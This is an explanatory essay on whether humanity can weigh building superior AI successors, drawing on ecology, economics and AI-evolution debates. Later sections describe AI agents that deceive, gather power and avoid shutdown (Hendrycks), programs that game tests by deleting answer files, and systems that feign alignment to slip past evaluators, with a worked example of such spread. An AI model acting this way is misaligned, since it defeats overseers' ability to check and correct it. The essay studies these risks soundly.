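# Can humanity weigh the pros and cons of creating artificial successors it could not later compete with or resist?

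## The question and the argument behind it

Humans may one day build artificial minds that exceed them in every capacity that confers power, including invention, planning, persuasion and war. Some researchers expect this, and a few would welcome it. Such minds could replace humanity as the main shaper of the future, and humans might then be unable to compete with them, resist them or undo the decision to create them. Anyone weighing the gains against the losses would have to do so before the minds exist, when nobody can observe how they behave. Whether this is possible is a question for ecologists and economists as much as for philosophers, and people have asked it in some form since the age of steam.

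Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, raised this question in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In a letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone called this impossible, that only proved "the mischief is already done". It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant seriously, since he also wrote that humans would probably live better as the machines' domestic animals than in their wild state.

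The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, reached the opposite conclusion. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports a 1998 biographical note in which Good later suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

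Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared humans facing robots to the South American marsupials that northern mammals displaced. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read that passage with alarm. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he might be making tools for "the technology that may replace our species". He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research while there was still time.

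### Superior, successor, superintelligence

"Superior" can mean stronger as a rival or better in worth, and something can be the first without being the second. Joy quotes an example from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Such replicators might be "superior in an evolutionary sense", Drexler wrote, without being valuable. Butler combined the two senses in his machines, which surpass humans in power and also in self-control, free of jealousy and avarice. Here, a superior competitor means a rival that wins contests for resources and power, whatever its moral worth.

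"Successor" is an even looser term. A successor can replace its predecessor, as Butler meant when he asked which creature would next hold supremacy over the earth. It can also descend from its predecessor. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) allowed that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Joy doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or human. A successor might also govern alongside the people who made it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) described a period around 2050 in which robot companies do the work and humans keep the vote, through which they maintain the tax laws and the legal rules written directly into the companies' software.

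In all of these cases, a successor can be defined as an artificial agent or population that takes over from humanity as the main shaper of the future, whether or not humans survive. Replacement plainly fits this definition. Descent fits too, although someone who counts an uploaded person as a person will see less loss in it. Shared government is harder to classify. It fits if the robot companies obey voters' laws only because they choose to, but not as long as voters can enforce those laws, because humans then still shape the future.

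A superintelligence is an artificial system, or a population of them, far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Good set a stricter threshold for his "ultraintelligent machine", which, in the passage that Barrat quotes, had to surpass the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Neither definition requires consciousness. In the conversation that first set Joy worrying, the philosopher John Searle objected to the inventor Ray Kurzweil that humans could not turn into robots because robots could not be conscious. If Searle was right, that counts against the idea that artificial successors would be humanity's descendants, and perhaps against their worth, but an unconscious system could still win a contest for resources.

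### What a meaningful weighing requires

A comparison of pros and cons can settle what to do only if it meets four conditions: enough foresight, a defensible standard of value, a legitimate decider, and the power to act on the verdict in time. Here, "meaningful weighing" means a comparison that meets all four. Each condition sometimes goes unmet in everyday decisions.

To weigh the pros and cons of creating artificial successors, humanity would need to meet four conditions. The first is foresight, which does not require perfect prediction. A farmer who sows without knowing the summer's rainfall still knows the range of past summers, and that is enough to choose a crop. The second is a defensible standard for ranking the possible outcomes, which even complete knowledge of them may not provide. The third is the right to decide for everyone affected. If one of three sisters sells the house all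 three inherited, she has no right to decide for the other two, even if she gets an excellent price. The fourth is reaching a verdict while there is still time to act on it.

People usually get by with much less than these conditions require. They take jobs and pass laws on thin evidence, and the results are tolerable because they can later quit the jobs and repeal the laws. How much foresight is enough therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it.

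### The sceptical argument

The argument that humanity cannot weigh the pros and cons of creating its successors is scattered across the literature. The version below is a reconstruction that none of the writers above states in this form.

1. A superior successor would leave humans unable to compete with it or resist it.
2. Humans could then no longer correct the mistake of having created it, if it was one, so the weighing must come first.
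3. Beforehand, humanity lacks the foresight, the agreed standard, the legitimate decider or the power to act that a meaningful weighing requires.
4. Humanity therefore cannot weigh the choice meaningfully.

The opening premise is nearly true by definition, since a superior competitor is one that wins. The dispute is over whether anything humans build would have to be such a competitor. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, answers that people can have powerful tools without building "a successor species", and he calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Good, by contrast, originally hoped for a machine far more capable than any human that stayed under human control, which would be a superintelligence without being a successor.

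The claim that mistakes could not be corrected is most plausible if control passes quickly. Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers, told Joy that humans would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. Gradual change leaves many chances to turn back, but people who have grown used to it may no longer want to. Butler feared something close to this when he described humans as "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

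The premise about what humanity lacks joins its four conditions with "or", so the sceptic needs only one of them to fail. Earlier writers between them cast doubt on all four. Joy wrote that if humans could agree "as a species, what we wanted", they might understand what to relinquish, but he did not think they had agreed. He also pointed out that companies under commercial pressure were doing almost all the development of the new technologies, and a company's board has no obvious authority to decide for everyone else. Good, later in life, thought that rivalry between nations would defeat any attempt to stop. When he was younger, he had raised a difficulty about foresight, perhaps without intending to. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Barrat notes most people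 leave out when they quote him. If the instructions for control have to come from the machine, nobody has them when deciding whether to build it.

The argument works only if "lacks" means "lacks and cannot acquire in time". Humanity has no settled procedure today for making this kind of choice, but that doesn't mean it could never set one up. Aguirre's proposal depends on that possibility. He wants hard global limits that hold AI at roughly human capability, but he leaves open going further after strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue". If he is right, the sceptic describes the present correctly but is wrong to treat it as permanent.

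The conclusion also does not show that creating successors would be bad. If humans cannot weigh creation, they cannot fully weigh refusal either, and refusal has its own risks. In the 1960s, during a nuclear arms race, Good thought humanity might not survive a refusal. But people can reconsider a refusal, at least if it holds and they survive it, whereas they could no longer decide the matter after creating a superior successor.

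### AI in late 2026

The time available to weigh the pros and cons beforehand depends on how fast AI systems improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, publishes a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a system completes half the time. On METR's original chart the horizon of the leading systems doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress continued, but the systems did worse where the work called for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they fell short of humans at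 scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason for caution about handing the weighing itself to an AI system.

It is easy to read too much into METR's chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. It also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

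The developers also publish estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document for its Opus 5.5 model and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR examined the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. Its report of 5 November, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of that acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and called the number very uncertain. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered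 most useful.

Research can run at double speed without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out in September what the latter would take. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Two feedbacks act on it. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms yield more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. The model expresses the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. Let *a* be the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, *b* that of new improvements to AI capability, and *c* that of capability to efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth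 in human labour or computing power, when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues quantified this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models. They calculated that, to meet it, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents was 9 per cent.

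Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use their model to show that it might not, if new ideas become harder to find or if computing power or data runs short. An acceleration could also be confined largely to work whose results are easy to check, while the broader abilities a system would need to rival humanity lag behind. But the 9 per cent figure predates METR's report on Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the uncertainty in both their data and their model as vast. They also find that the effect has been growing lately, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

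## What happens to a species that meets a superior competitor

The sceptical argument begins from the claim that humans could not compete with or resist a superior successor. Moravec drew a harsher conclusion from biology in his 1998 book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, in a passage that Joy quotes at length: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors."

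Moravec's example was the meeting of the mammals of North and South America. In his account, marsupials populated South America ten million years ago, and a sunken isthmus at Panama cut them off from the north. When the isthmus rose, northern placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems needed "only a few thousand years" to eliminate almost all of the southern marsupials. He thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up their prices until humans could no longer afford to live.

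A species can lose a competition for resources without going extinct. Ecologists have a theory of when extinction follows, and they can test it against the fossil record.

### Competitive exclusion

A species' niche is the conditions and resources it needs, such as a range of temperatures, a kind of food or a place to nest. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) summarises the competitive exclusion principle, that species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. Resources are limited, and the better competitor ends up with all of them. Real niches are rarely identical, so it matters how much overlap the weaker species can tolerate.

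The Lotka-Volterra competition equations give an answer. They bear the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed this kind of mathematics in the 1920s. Let *H* be the number of humans and *R* the number of rivals:

growth of *H* = *r* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *αR*) / *K*)

growth of *R* = *s* × *R* × (1 − (*R* + *βH*) / *L*)

The carrying capacities *K* and *L* are the numbers of humans and rivals that the environment could support if each lived alone. The rates *r* and *s* are how fast each population grows when it is small and has plenty of room. The coefficient *α* is the room that one rival takes from humans, measured in humans. If *α* is 0.9, ten rivals crowd humans as much as nine extra people would. Likewise, *β* is the effect of one human on the rivals.

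Suppose that the environment could support 100 humans or 150 rivals, and that the rivals have reached 150 while humans have become rare. If *α* is 0.9, the rivals fill 0.9 × 150 = 135 human places. Only 100 exist, so the remaining humans die out. If *β* is 0.5, even 100 humans would fill only 50 of the rivals' 150 places, so humans could not eliminate the rivals in the same way.

If *α* is 0.5, the 150 rivals fill 75 human places, leaving 25, so a small human population can grow. Both populations stop changing when *H* + 0.5*R* = 100 and *R* + 0.5*H* = 150, which gives about 133 rivals and 33 humans, a third of the former human population.

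Between these two cases the rival's carrying capacity and growth rate stay the same, and only its effect on humans changes. With *β* at 0.5 throughout, humans persist as long as *α* × *L* is smaller than *K*, which in this example means an *α* below two thirds. The growth rates *r* and *s* do not appear in that condition. A rival that multiplies faster wins sooner, but multiplying faster does not decide whether it wins. A larger carrying capacity can decide it, and so can damage to the human one:

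| Human capacity (*K*) | Rival capacity (*L*) | *α* | Human places that the rivals fill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.9 | 135 | Humans die out |
| 100 | 150 | 0.5 | 75 | About 33 humans, 133 rivals |
| 100 | 250 | 0.5 | 125 | Humans die out |
| 70 | 150 | 0.5 | 75 | Humans die out |

In the human case, *K* would be the number of people that the available farmland, water, energy and climate could support. *L* would be the number of AI systems, and their data centres, factories and robots, that the available energy and materials could run. *α* would measure how much the machines reduce the resources available to people. It could be well above zero even though machines don't eat, because a solar farm built on a wheat field leaves people with less food. *β* would measure how much people reduce the resources available to the machines, for instance by heating their homes with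 electricity. At present *β* is probably negative, because AI systems could not last without the people who build the chips and run the power stations. *α* is also negative wherever AI helps people to grow more food. Both signs could change once machines can maintain and copy themselves.

The equations require only two populations that grow and use up resources, so they apply whether or not AI systems evolve as organisms do. They leave out fighting, trade and law, and treat the coefficients as fixed. But an intelligent rival could raise or lower *α* by choosing where to build, and so could humans, as long as they can influence those choices.

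### The American interchange

Moravec was right that the two faunas fared unequally when they met. *In the Wake of Invasion* reports that more than half of South America's present mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of North America's have southern ancestry. But his figure of a few thousand years is far too short. In *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) collected dates from 87 publications and concluded that animals and plants crossed sporadically from about 23 million years ago, long before the land bridge was complete, and continuously from about 15 million years ago.

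Palaeontologists had several possible explanations for the imbalance. Northern mammals might have moved south more often than southern ones moved north, they might have split into more new genera after arriving, or the southern natives might have died out faster. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, tested these explanations on nearly 20,000 fossil finds, using statistical methods that allow for gaps in the record. During the Pleistocene, which began 2.6 million years ago and included the ice ages, mammals moved south at almost the same rate as they moved north (0.65 and 0.60 crossings per genus per million years). The immigrants in South America also did not diversify significantly faster than those in North America.

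In the Pliocene, just before the main exchange of mammals between North and South America, southern natives went extinct at a rate of 0.32 per million years, compared with 0.18 for northern natives. The number of native South American genera fell by 52 per cent, which left few southern mammals to go north.

Competition from northern mammals is one of several possible causes of that collapse. Another is the climate of southern South America, which was becoming cooler and drier. Carrillo and colleagues also mention a meteorite that struck the Pampas, in Argentina, about 3.3 million years ago, around the time when 37 per cent of the genera there died out. They find predation more plausible than competition as the cause of the native hoofed mammals' decline, because these animals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. Most of the fossils come from the south of the continent, so nobody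 knows whether the tropics suffered as badly. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said that several causes had probably combined and called the old account that southern mammals were less competitive oversimplified.

If competition destroyed any southern group, it was probably the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials that included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms. They resembled the northern carnivores closely enough to hunt the same prey. But Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, found that about 17 million years ago sparassodont species began dying out faster than new ones appeared, at least eight million years before the northern carnivores arrived. Tarquini and colleagues detected no significant link between how the sparassodonts fared and the number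 of other predator species, but the sparassodonts did worse when there were fewer kinds of prey.

Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile compared the climates in which the last southern sabre-tooth, *Thylacosmilus*, and two northern species of *Smilodon* lived. One *Smilodon* tolerated similar climates but has left no known fossils in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* lived at the time. The other's climate range overlapped little with that of *Thylacosmilus*. This evidence is thin because it rests on 6 to 12 finds per species for the main period, and because one predator driving out the other could also leave a small overlap. But it fits the early decline. Writing in The Conversation, the palaeontologist Christine Janis concluded that the supposed competitors probably never met, and that the northern carnivores spread through territory its previous occupants had left.

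Humans may be the most destructive newcomers that South America's mammals ever met. *Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama* attributes the loss of most mammals over 44 kilograms to people who arrived more than 12,000 years ago. A more recent paper, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks*, treats the evidence as inconclusive and allows that climate change may have been the cause, or that hunting may have finished off animals already in decline. If people were responsible, they exterminated these mammals mostly by hunting them, not by competing with them for food.

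Similarly, ecologists can name few whole species that a competitor introduced by people has eliminated without help from predation, disease or habitat loss. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds by eating them. Competition did play a part when American grey squirrels replaced red squirrels across most of England, but the greys also carry a virus that kills reds, and red squirrels still live in Scotland and on several islands. Nobody knows exactly what share of such losses competition caused, because it usually acts together with other causes and leaves less evidence than a predator does.

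### Neanderthals and gorillas

The extinction of the Neanderthals is a recurring comparison in writing about AI. Aguirre writes in Keep the Future Human that humans last shared the earth with other minds that spoke and built technology some 40,000 years ago, and that those minds went extinct "wholly or in part" because of humans. Of all the cases, the Neanderthals come closest to the high-overlap version of the competition equations, since they hunted many of the same animals as modern humans and sheltered in the same caves.

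The cause of the Neanderthals' extinction remains in dispute. They lived in small, scattered groups that inbreeding may have weakened, and the climate of ice-age Europe changed abruptly. They also had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. If the main reason for calling modern humans superior is that they survived, it is circular to cite their survival as evidence that superior competitors eliminate inferior ones. Moravec's general claim has the same problem unless he measures superiority by something other than the outcome.

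Gorillas are a clearer case because humans are plainly the more capable species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized the comparison by asking whether humans could keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves, given that gorillas have no control over humans. Gorillas live largely on leaves, stems and fruit that people do not want, so the two species hardly compete for food. But gorillas are in danger because people clear their forests, shoot them for meat and infect them with diseases.

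Gorillas have recovered where people have stopped doing these things. Mountain gorillas numbered a few hundred in the 1980s and now number about a thousand, after decades of guarded parks and veterinary care. Their recovery shows that a much weaker species can survive beside a stronger one, but gorillas had no part in the decisions that first endangered them and then saved them. Humans in that position would survive alongside their successors but would no longer control their own future.

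### The economic reply

Humans, unlike gorillas, can trade. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from exchange even if one of them does everything better. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 pages of software or prepare ten meals, while a person can write one page or prepare one meal. To prepare one meal, the system gives up ten pages of software, while the person gives up only one, so the two can produce more in total if the person cooks and the system writes.

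The principle guarantees that the person has something to sell, but not that the wage will be enough to live on. If an AI system costs $1 an hour and makes ten times as many meals per hour as a human cook, an employer will pay the cook at most $0.10 an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day, regardless of the cost of living.

The ceiling is higher if AI is scarce. At $200 an hour for the same system, the cook could earn up to $20. Limited supplies of chips and electricity may therefore protect wages for some time, as will any work that AI still does badly or that customers want a human to do. But if firms can keep adding AI systems at $1 an hour, competition will push the price back down. Moravec also argued that people who lived by entertaining and serving one another would still have to buy food and goods from automated industries, and robots would not spend the money on human services in return.

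Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, so a dime might buy more than it does now. But automation cannot increase the supply of land and energy as easily as the supply of meals, and AI firms want them too. If a firm earns more from covering a field with solar panels than people can pay for the wheat, the panels replace the wheat. This is the coefficient *α* again, acting through prices, and it can happen without anyone wishing humans harm. The theory of trade also assumes that each side keeps its property and may turn down a bargain, but someone strong enough to take the field has less reason to pay for it.

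If wages can no longer support people, they will need another income. Moravec pointed out that shareholders keep collecting dividends after a company has replaced its last employee. A person who owned ten AI systems, each earning ten cents an hour after costs, would receive $24 a day without working. But most people own little capital. In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

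Moravec also proposed taxing robot companies and paying the money as pensions, with a retirement age that falls gradually "towards birth". He took encouragement from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour already support the citizens in comfort. But those citizens hold political power over the foreign workers, and might not stay comfortable for long if the workers were stronger. Moravec noted that communities that tax too heavily would drive the companies away.

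Legal protection could reduce the overlap directly. Moravec wanted to keep the earth for biological humans. Under his plan, anyone who wished to become a robot of unlimited power would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet, and superintelligence could grow freely only in space. Separating the niches this way would keep *α* low even if the population of machines became enormous, provided the machines stayed off the earth.

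Moravec wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, but that the future belonged to "wild" ones. This did not trouble him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a review of the book, described his robot corporations as "owned only nominally by people". Claims to shares, pensions and a reserved planet hold only as far as someone is willing and able to enforce them, and people may gradually lose that ability as institutions need them less.

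Moravec's analogy is weakest in the step from superiority to extinction, where he relied on it most. Humans could share the world with far more capable machines that needed little of what people need or left them enough of it, while a rival only slightly better than humans could starve them if it competed for the same farmland. Overlap in needs and loss of habitat matter more than superiority alone, although the superior competitor decides how much habitat remains. To judge the danger beforehand, people would have to estimate how much land and energy the successors would eventually use and what, if anything, would make them stop, because a forecast of the successors' intelligence would not be enough.

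## Whether artificial systems would evolve into rivals

How much land and energy artificial successors would take depends on whether their behavior was designed or evolved. Engineers might build machines that stop expanding at a set limit. But natural selection has produced organisms that take whatever resources they can get, without anyone designing them to. If AI systems evolved as organisms do, they could become rivals to humans even if every developer meant them to be harmless.

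### The requirements for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. These requirements don't depend on genes or life, so they can apply to software.

AI models differ because developers use different data and methods, but copies of a single model are usually identical. A company may run thousands of copies from the same file, and copying a file rarely introduces errors. By comparison, a cell copying its DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before it corrects most of the mistakes. Copies of a model start to differ when someone trains one further on specialized material, or when they accumulate their own instructions and memories as they work.

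A copy of a model is identical to the original, but a new version inherits from the old one much more loosely. Engineers may train the new version from scratch while reusing code, data and methods from the old one. They also borrow from rival companies, so a model can inherit as much from a competitor's product as from its predecessor.

Models also reproduce at different rates, in that companies run more copies of popular ones and retire unpopular ones. For now, people make these decisions. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

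Selection also acts on the companies that build the models. Companies differ in their working practices, which they pass on to new staff and copy from one another. Some companies grow while others fail. This selection among companies can undo an engineer's selection among models. An engineer may discard every model that misleads customers, but if customers cannot tell and misleading models earn more, a less scrupulous company will grow at the expense of the engineer's company.

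### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of competition could cause humanity to lose control of its future. He reasoned that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By this he meant that they would pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, which they could do without having feelings.

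He supported the premise about AI development with a story about delegation. In it, companies give AI agents more and more work because the agents are cheaper and more reliable than people. Supervisors check the results carefully at first but stop after months without a mistake. The companies then give the agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Any company or country that holds back falls behind those that delegate more. Once AI agents also design the next generation of agents, people have little influence over what that generation is like.

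The premise about selfishness depends on what competition rewards. Hendrycks compared an agent told not to break the law with one told only not to get caught breaking it. The two behave alike most of the time, but the second has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help it. Companies copy the agents that do better. Hendrycks expected the same process to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid shutdown. A few developers who built altruistic agents would not prevent this, because their agents would lose to the others.

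Evolution has also produced cooperation, mostly between relatives or between animals that can return each other's favours. Hendrycks thought neither mechanism was likely to protect humans from AI systems superior to them in every respect. Software shares no ancestry with people, and it would gain little from their favours if it could do everything better itself.

The lawbreaking agent's advantage depends on how well people enforce the law. Suppose a crime earns a company $1 million and investigators discover one such crime in twenty. A fine above $20 million would make the crime unprofitable on average, and competition would then favour the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks allowed for this when he described agents that risk getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. His argument must therefore also assume that competition will weaken enforcement as well as the companies' own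 caution. Governments competing over AI might well relax their rules, but they do not have to.

Hendrycks also argued that AI systems could evolve far faster than animals. They might modify themselves thousands of times an hour and pass through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But selection can act on a change only after it has been tested. A program can run through a set of coding problems in minutes, while it may take years to tell whether a new business strategy was good or merely lucky. Selection could therefore be very fast for skill at short tasks but much slower for the long-term pursuit of power, unless the systems could practice that pursuit in realistic simulations.

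### Dogs, viruses and commercial models

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's requirements, but dog breeding satisfies them too. Puppies differ in temperament and partly inherit it, and people have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks used a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drew a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between blind and deliberate selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but they think the distinction matters a great deal for predicting how AI systems will behave.

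To describe the difference, they use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree and places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how accurately individuals are copied, since very poor copying loses every improvement and perfect copying produces nothing new. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, a small change in an individual usually makes only a small difference to its success, so a population can improve step by step. Two more are how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether special cells such as eggs and sperm do the reproducing.

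Boudry and Friederich add how much traits spread between individuals that are not parent and offspring. They give most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process by designing the variants and choosing among them. The table compares four populations on some of these dimensions.

| Population | Source of new variation | How traits spread | Size of typical changes | What decides which ones reproduce |
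|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and mixing of the parents' genes | From parents to offspring | Small | Survival and mating |
| Dogs | Mutation and mixing of the parents' genes | From parents to offspring | Small | Mostly breeders |
| Viruses | Frequent copying errors | To offspring, with some exchange between strains | Mostly small | Success in infecting new hosts |
| Commercial AI models | Engineers and training | Between versions and between companies | Often large | Companies, guided by tests and sales |

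Dogs differ from wild animals only in what decides which ones reproduce, and that was enough to change their temperament. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred farmed foxes for tameness alone, and within ten generations some of them were seeking out human company. Commercial AI models differ from wild animals more than dogs do on every dimension in the table. Computer viruses copy themselves without anyone's permission, but most never mutate, so Boudry and Friederich count them as only marginally Darwinian.

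Human control of reproduction does not guarantee harmless results. Boudry and Friederich point out that some breeders want vicious dogs, and that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders may also fail to get what they want. *The artificial life lesson* describes experiments with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked that its output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another, the tests compared a program's output with the correct answers in a file. GenProg evolved a program that deleted the file, after which every program received a perfect score. People set the criteria in both experiments, but selection favored programs that did well on the tests, which did not quite measure what people wanted.

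Boudry and Friederich also deny that a ruthless market amounts to blind selection, because customers and engineers can see what they are choosing. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. The aviation comparison is only partly reassuring. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so the airline has strong reasons to prevent it. An AI system may harm people who never bought it, or the harm may appear long after the company has taken its profit.

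A clever system might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to deceive people for its own survival, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness began. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who wanted evolution to explain the selfishness. But training might produce a selfish system in some other way, and Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule this out.

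Boudry and Friederich argue that if AI systems designed their own successors, the systems' foresight would guide selection even if humans lost control of it. This would be little comfort to people unless the systems' criteria suited them, and AI systems would have no particular reason to select for human convenience. Harris (2026) models this process mathematically, replacing random mutation with a directed tree of possible programs. Each program determines the design of its descendants, and humans keep partial control through a "fitness function" that allocates limited computing resources among them.

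### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). They wrote about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This distinction resembles the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domestic and feral populations.

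The best-known artificial ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived on those parasites, without anyone selecting for them. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala (2026) reported an experiment in which programs copied themselves and were also given tasks. The tasks changed how the programs replicated, and replication changed how they came to solve the tasks. Someone who controls only the goals of such a system may therefore affect how it reproduces in ways nobody intended.

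Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Breeders selected cattle and crops for traits that had no bearing on whether people could control them, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

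Chess programs are a weak example because, as Boudry himself pointed out in his paper with Friederich, they lack "situational awareness", meaning any conception of what they are, how people trained them or how they affect the world. He and Friederich reported a widespread expectation that companies would have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness, because such systems would be more powerful. Chess programs show that skill can grow a great deal without bringing a drive for independence, but they are little evidence about systems that understand who can switch them off.

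In its statement, the centre also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats a similar problem mathematically. Each type of AI has a growth factor, the number by which its population multiplies in one round, and selection favours the type with the highest factor. In the simplest case, evaluators identify self-directed systems without error and restrict their copying. If the restriction is severe enough, aligned systems spread even when alignment lowers their own growth factor. But some systems might only appear aligned to the evaluators, or replicate through channels that humans do not control.

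To see the effect of such a disguise, suppose that obedient systems multiply by 1.10 in each round and self-directed systems by 1.20, because obedience rules out some profitable actions. If evaluators find and delete half of the self-directed systems in every round, their growth factor falls to 1.20 × 0.5 = 0.60, and they die out. Now suppose that one system in a thousand is self-directed but behaves well during tests, so that evaluators catch only 5 per cent of this kind in each round. Its growth factor is 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14, which is higher than 1.10, and after about 200 rounds it makes up the majority.

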